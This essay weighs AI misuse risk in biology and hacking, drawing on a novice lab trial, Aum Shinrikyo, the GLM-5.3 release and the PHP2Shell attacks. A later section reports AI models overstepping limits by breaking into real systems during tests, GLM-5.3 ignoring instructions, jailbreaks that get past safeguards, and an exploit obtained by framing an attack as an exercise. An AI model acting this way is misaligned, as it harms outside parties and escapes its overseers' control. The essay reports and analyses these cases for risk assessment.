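A limit on chips can at best delay when somebody gets a dangerous system. After that, safety depends on how hard it is to use the system to kill a great many people. An attacker still needs materials, practical skill and secrecy, and has to get past the victims' defences. These obstacles differ greatly between biology and hacking, so evidence about one field is a poor guide to the other.

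### A laboratory full of novices

Most of the evidence about AI and biological weapons comes from written work, such as exam answers and research plans. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, access to a laboratory for eight weeks. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The novices worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, though not a dangerous one.

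Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks. The difference was not significant, nor was it for any individual task. Growing cells came closest to a significant difference, where 69 per cent succeeded with models and 55 per cent without. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference.

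This is weaker evidence against uplift than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). So the models may have helped a little or not at all, but they almost certainly didn't turn novices into competent virologists.

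Small gains could still matter if they compound. If a project has five stages and a novice has a 30 per cent chance at each, the chance of finishing is 0.24 per cent. If a model makes success at each stage 1.4 times as likely, the chance of finishing rises to about 1.3 per cent, more than five times as high. The trial found no evidence of compounding, since the pooled estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.3, no larger than for a single task. This may be because the same few able people tend to succeed at everything, with or without help.

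The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and novices have trouble recognising such errors. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because laboratory work is easier to learn by watching somebody do it. Heavy users of the models were no better at growing cells than light users. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without grew more convinced that models would have helped them.

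The models in the trial are well over a year old. Anthropic's exercises with Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that newer ones speed up written research a great deal, and a novice with one of them might do better than the novices did in 2025. But the trial was much easier than a real attack. The organisers supplied a well-equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants didn't have to join the tasks into one project or hide from the police.

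### Money, scientists and intent

In the early 1990s, the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo had resources that most would-be mass murderers lack: thousands of followers, a fortune of at least hundreds of millions of dollars by most estimates, university-trained chemists and biologists, and private land to work on. The police were slow to investigate because of its status as a religious organisation. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to kill on a very large scale.

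Aum tried several times to attack people with biological agents, but apparently killed nobody. Its attacks with sarin, a nerve agent, killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Thousands more needed treatment. The cult's leaders rushed the subway attack because they expected a police raid, and the raids that followed ended the programme. Ten skilled people with $1 million would start with far less than Aum had.

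Aum is good evidence that money, degrees and intent are not enough. But it is a single case, and a competent adviser might have fixed some of what went wrong. The cult's scientists lacked the practical experience to see their own mistakes, and it is hard to admit failure in a group that demands obedience to its leader. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from the Center for a New American Security that AI could speed up attempts to get biological agents by troubleshooting failed experiments. Aum needed that kind of help. So did the novices in the 2025 trial, but the models of the time often failed to give it.

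The same paper divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the number of attempts, the success rate and the severity of a success. The first two correspond to *N* and *q* in the small model of risk. The paper calls it a "realistic possibility", with low confidence, that using AI to coordinate attackers would raise all three. Because the three are multiplied together, a 40 per cent rise in each, which might look unimportant on its own, would make the expected harm 2.7 times as large.

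Few terrorists have tried to follow Aum's example. Most prefer weapons that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and a language model does little to change that preference. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects extremists to exploit AI as it spreads into everyday software, with an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It lists propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. That seems right for terrorism in general, but it is less reassuring about catastrophes, which would probably come from an unusual group such as Aum.

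The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) starts from a hypothetical attack and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it. It closes with nine predictions about how the first such attack may happen. The predictions are falsifiable, which is unusual in this field and welcome. But because they describe how an attack will happen, a long period without one would do little to test them.

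### After the release of GLM-5.3

Warnings about hacking have been more urgent because an attacker who uses only software needs no germs or laboratory. Events have already tested some of these warnings. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it wrote that the fallout from the spread of such hacking abilities "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

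GLM-5.3 then gave everyone a model that was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. More than a month after the weights came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, found little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have accelerated attacks but not caused "a step change in risk". He added that people who raised the alarm about open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction, which looked likely to fail.

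A run of serious software flaws that some people called Black October followed a few weeks later, and Lambert (2026) returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by what he had written but admitted he was nervous about it because he is not a security expert. He thought he should have said what "fine" meant. The word suited readers who already expected a hard period of adjustment, but for others it undersold what he described as a coming, expensive change in how the whole industry works with software.

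The dispute is partly about vocabulary, because nobody had said in advance how many victims would make a "disaster" or how few would be "fine". A more serious weakness in Lambert's comparison is that defenders had already had almost five months with Mythos Preview by the time anyone could download GLM-5.3. A quiet September is therefore much weaker evidence about what would have happened in April, without that head start, than about a release that followed one.

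The technical warnings hold up better than the predictions of disaster. For example, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox for about $1,000. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that Epoch AI spent a total of more than $100,000, mostly on preparation and earlier tests. To attack the most recent releases, the model had to combine the flaw that Firefox's makers had just fixed with another that nobody had published. No provider of the model refused the work, although it looked just like a real attack apart from being labelled a security exercise. A similar effort against Chrome also cost about $100,000 and failed.

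Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. Lambert points out that an exploit is only one step, because a hacker still has to get people to visit the web page that carries it. Epoch AI's claim that a stranger could steal a Firefox user's files for $1,000 is therefore consistent with Lambert's claim that few people had apparently done anything of the kind.

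### PHP2Shell

Black October's biggest scare came from PHP, a programming language that a large share of the world's websites depend on. Researchers using AI had found two critical flaws in it, together known as PHP2Shell, that in combination let an outsider run commands on a server. Emergency patches came out on 21 October, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the worldwide rush to install them. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to use the flaws came four days before the patches, and that mass activity began soon after the patches were released.

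The attacks went badly at first. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Japanese banks still went offline, so the alarm disrupted services even where nobody had broken in.

Little had changed four days later. In SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, one security researcher firmly denies that "reliable, indiscriminate exploitation" was under way. A laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Another researcher had seen 35 attempts succeed, but only on decoy servers he had set up to be easy targets. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government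 agency.

On 28 October, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported findings by the Israeli security company Dream about an attacker with suspected links to China. The attacker found about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet, narrowed them to 240 suitable targets in four countries, and took complete control of 25. Three of those belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, where the attacker then stole passwords.

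Dream found signs of AI help, including an installed copy of Anthropic's Claude Code and a hacking tool set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had written parts of them. This is decent evidence that the attacker used AI, but not that the attacker needed it, since a group with state backing could probably have done much of the work without it. GLM-5.3 does not appear in the reported evidence.

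In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years before it became public. Arghire (2026) then reported a new flaw that reopened the same way in, in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted. By the standard of a catastrophe, 25 servers is very few.

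### What three quiet months can show

GLM-5.3 had been free to download for about three months by early December. If catastrophic attacks happened at random, at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in three months would be exp(−λ/4). That chance is 5 per cent if attacks average one a month (λ = 12), 88 per cent if they average one every two years, and 99.5 per cent if they average one every fifty years, the invented rate in the small model.

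Three months without a catastrophe is therefore strong evidence against a rate of one a month, but little evidence against a rate of one every two years, which would still be appalling. The evidence against frequent catastrophes is also a little weaker than the formula suggests, because the rate may not be steady. Attackers need time to learn a new tool and build an operation around it, and spies who break into a network try to stay unnoticed for as long as they can.

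We can learn more from those months about ordinary attacks, which are common enough to count. A model able to build exploits had been public for weeks when a flaw appeared in software that much of the web runs on, and thousands of people tried to exploit the flaw at once. The internet was not wrecked, which suggests that cheap access to such a model was not enough to wreck it. In late October, at least, finding a method that worked on one server was still very different from applying it reliably to a million different ones.

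### What defenders can do with the lag

Open models trail closed ones in hacking by a few months, and this gap is an adaptation buffer of the kind Toner describes. The clearest attempt so far to use such a buffer is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

Finding the 10,000 vulnerabilities in Project Glasswing protects nobody until someone has written a fix and the owner of each affected machine has installed it. AI speeds up the search and can help write the fix, but installation depends on millions of separate people, many of whom are busy or don't know they run the software. When the PHP patches came out, many servers were running outdated versions of the language. If owners update half of the remaining unpatched machines each month, about 30,000 out of a million are still exposed after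 five months.

Fixing a flaw in public can temporarily increase the risk of an attack, because an attacker can work backwards from the fix, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to install, and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, but GLM-5.3 built its exploits in less than two days, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

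Bernardi and colleagues take a wider view of what a society can do with the time. They describe harm as a chain of five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes initial harm, and more serious harm follows. Controls on models and chips act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, by making attempts rarer (avoidance), less likely to succeed (defence) or less damaging (remedy). The infrastructure examples below are theirs, and the biological ones extend the same scheme.

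| | Attack on critical infrastructure | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International agreements on bringing attackers to justice, better detection of intruders | Suppliers who check their customers |
| Defence | AI-assisted security, networks for sharing warnings | Vaccines, clean indoor air, protective equipment |
| Remedy | Spare capacity, plans for rapid repair, compensation | Stocks of medicine, hospitals with room for a surge of patients |

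Unlike controls on AI, adaptation works no matter who has the system or how they got it. It also doesn't interfere with useful work, whereas a model that refuses to discuss viruses can hinder the students and scientists who fight disease. But adaptation seldom happens by itself. Bernardi and colleagues point out that British pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because people learned to be careful around cars.

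Biological defenses also take longer to put in place than software defenses. A company can send out a software patch in a day, but making a vaccine and giving it to a whole population takes many months at best. A five-month buffer that helps Firefox might be almost worthless to a health ministry that starts preparing only when the buffer begins.

### A normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that society should treat AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. On their view, a new ability changes the world only when people put it to use, which takes decades because organisations have to rearrange themselves around it. Factories, for example, bought electric motors long before they worked out how to lay out their buildings to make good use of them. If so, limiting who has a model matters much less than strengthening the possible targets of an attack.

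One argument about misuse is that a model lacks the context to recognize it. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, so the model is a bad place to stop fraud. An email filter has a far better chance because it can check the message, the sender and thousands of similar messages. A model also can't tell a real security exercise from an attack described as one, and that description was all Epoch AI needed to get a model's help.

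The events of October 2026 fit this view fairly well. A strong hacking model was free to access, but the damage depended mainly on how hard the flaws were to exploit and how fast people patched them. Emergency coordination and ordinary security work did much to limit the harm.

But slow adoption can favour the attacker. A hospital has to test and schedule an update while keeping its patients safe, and a criminal has to do none of this. If defenders of water systems take ten years to adopt AI and attackers take ten weeks, the slowness that Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring adds to the danger. Their view also depends on AI remaining a tool that people direct, as they expect it to. Most of their reasons for reassurance about misuse would still hold if they were a little wrong about timing, but not if a system could do the attacker's work unaided.

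### If the system can do the rest

Many of the obstacles described so far come from attackers' lack of skill. Novices couldn't tell good advice from bad, Aum's scientists couldn't diagnose their failures, and most people who tried PHP2Shell couldn't make it work. AGI could make up for much of this. It could watch an experiment through a camera, notice the mistake and explain what to do next. That would be more like having a patient expert in the room than using a chatbot from 2025.

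Few people want to kill indiscriminately, and few have the skill to do it on a vast scale. Aum Shinrikyo was unusual because it had the desire and some of the skill. If an AI system supplied the skill, attackers would be more effective, and anyone with the desire and a copy of the system would be a potential attacker.

In the small model of risk, small actors made perhaps two attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100 chance of success. If AGI led to 20 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10 chance, *Nq* would rise from 0.02 to 2. With a one-year lag, the 15-year risk would rise from about 13 per cent to 80 per cent, the maximum possible because the model uses an invented 80 per cent chance that the system arrives at all. With an eight-year lag, the risk would rise from 4 per cent to 59 per cent. Nobody knows whether AGI would have so large an effect, but the calculation shows how much the lower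 risk in the original example depended on attackers being few and incompetent.

An attacker with a capable AI system would still need physical materials to make a biological weapon, and the system cannot make a careful supplier sell them illegally. Experiments would also take time, however good the system's advice. The attacker might hire people who don't know what they are helping with, or pay an automated laboratory to do the work, but every extra person or company might notice something suspicious. These are the obstacles that governments can strengthen in advance without knowing which AI system an attacker will have.

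A developer that kept AGI behind its own service could also have it refuse harmful requests, but this protection is incomplete. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company can fix a model it hosts, but only after it learns of a jailbreak.

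### Owners who mean no harm

A careless owner can cause a catastrophe without skill, materials or a motive if the system does harm by itself. Incidents involving several leading laboratories in 2026 showed how easily a system can do harm by itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but someone had misconfigured the tests and connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

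After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, similar incidents were reported at Meta and Google. In August, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed that one of its models hacked another company during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

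Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the test environments were faulty and that the models did not outsmart the people overseeing them. He says years-old security standards would have prevented the failures, and suggests that Congress could require laboratories to report such incidents. Anthropic also faulted its models, judging their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

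Both explanations can be true, since it took both a bad configuration and a reckless model to cause a break-in. Thallam's explanation is reassuring about the models but worrying about their developers. These are some of the richest AI companies, their staff know a great deal about computer security, and they were running the tests to find out how dangerous the models were. If they can leave a test connected to the internet, a less experienced company with a more capable system could easily do the same.

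None of the incidents came near a catastrophe, and in that respect they were like the ordinary accidents engineers learn from. The laboratories can now check their test environments, and presumably have, but they can't assume that the next oversight will involve a system as limited as these. After a break-in by a model that stops when its task is done, there is time to apologize and repair the damage, but there might not be if the system could copy itself elsewhere and resist removal.

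People who run AI models outside the laboratories add to the risk. In some of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anyone can run that model unsupervised and give it access to real accounts, and some people will do so out of impatience or curiosity.

### Would defenders have something better?

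The usual answer is that defenders would also have AGI, and theirs would be better. Leading companies and governments would be months or years ahead of small attackers and have thousands of times the computing power. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 during a break-in at the company, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article in The Next Web, Papadatos calls that overstated.

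How much a stronger AI system helps defenders depends on the kind of attack. In software, a defender with a stronger model can search the same code before the attacker does, and a fix lasts unless someone finds a way round it. A strong enough defender might eventually remove most of the flaws that weaker models can find. In biology, the defender has to protect every person, while the attacker may need only one release, and better AI speeds up vaccine design much more than manufacturing. Whoever has the stronger system also has the advantage, and that might be a company with no duty to protect a distant hospital or waterworks.

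If a careless first builder lets the most capable system in the world escape, defenders' own AI systems would offer almost no protection, because all of them would be weaker. Defenders would have to rely on what people had set up beforehand, such as offline backups, machinery that people can run by hand, and somebody with the authority and nerve to switch off a data centre.
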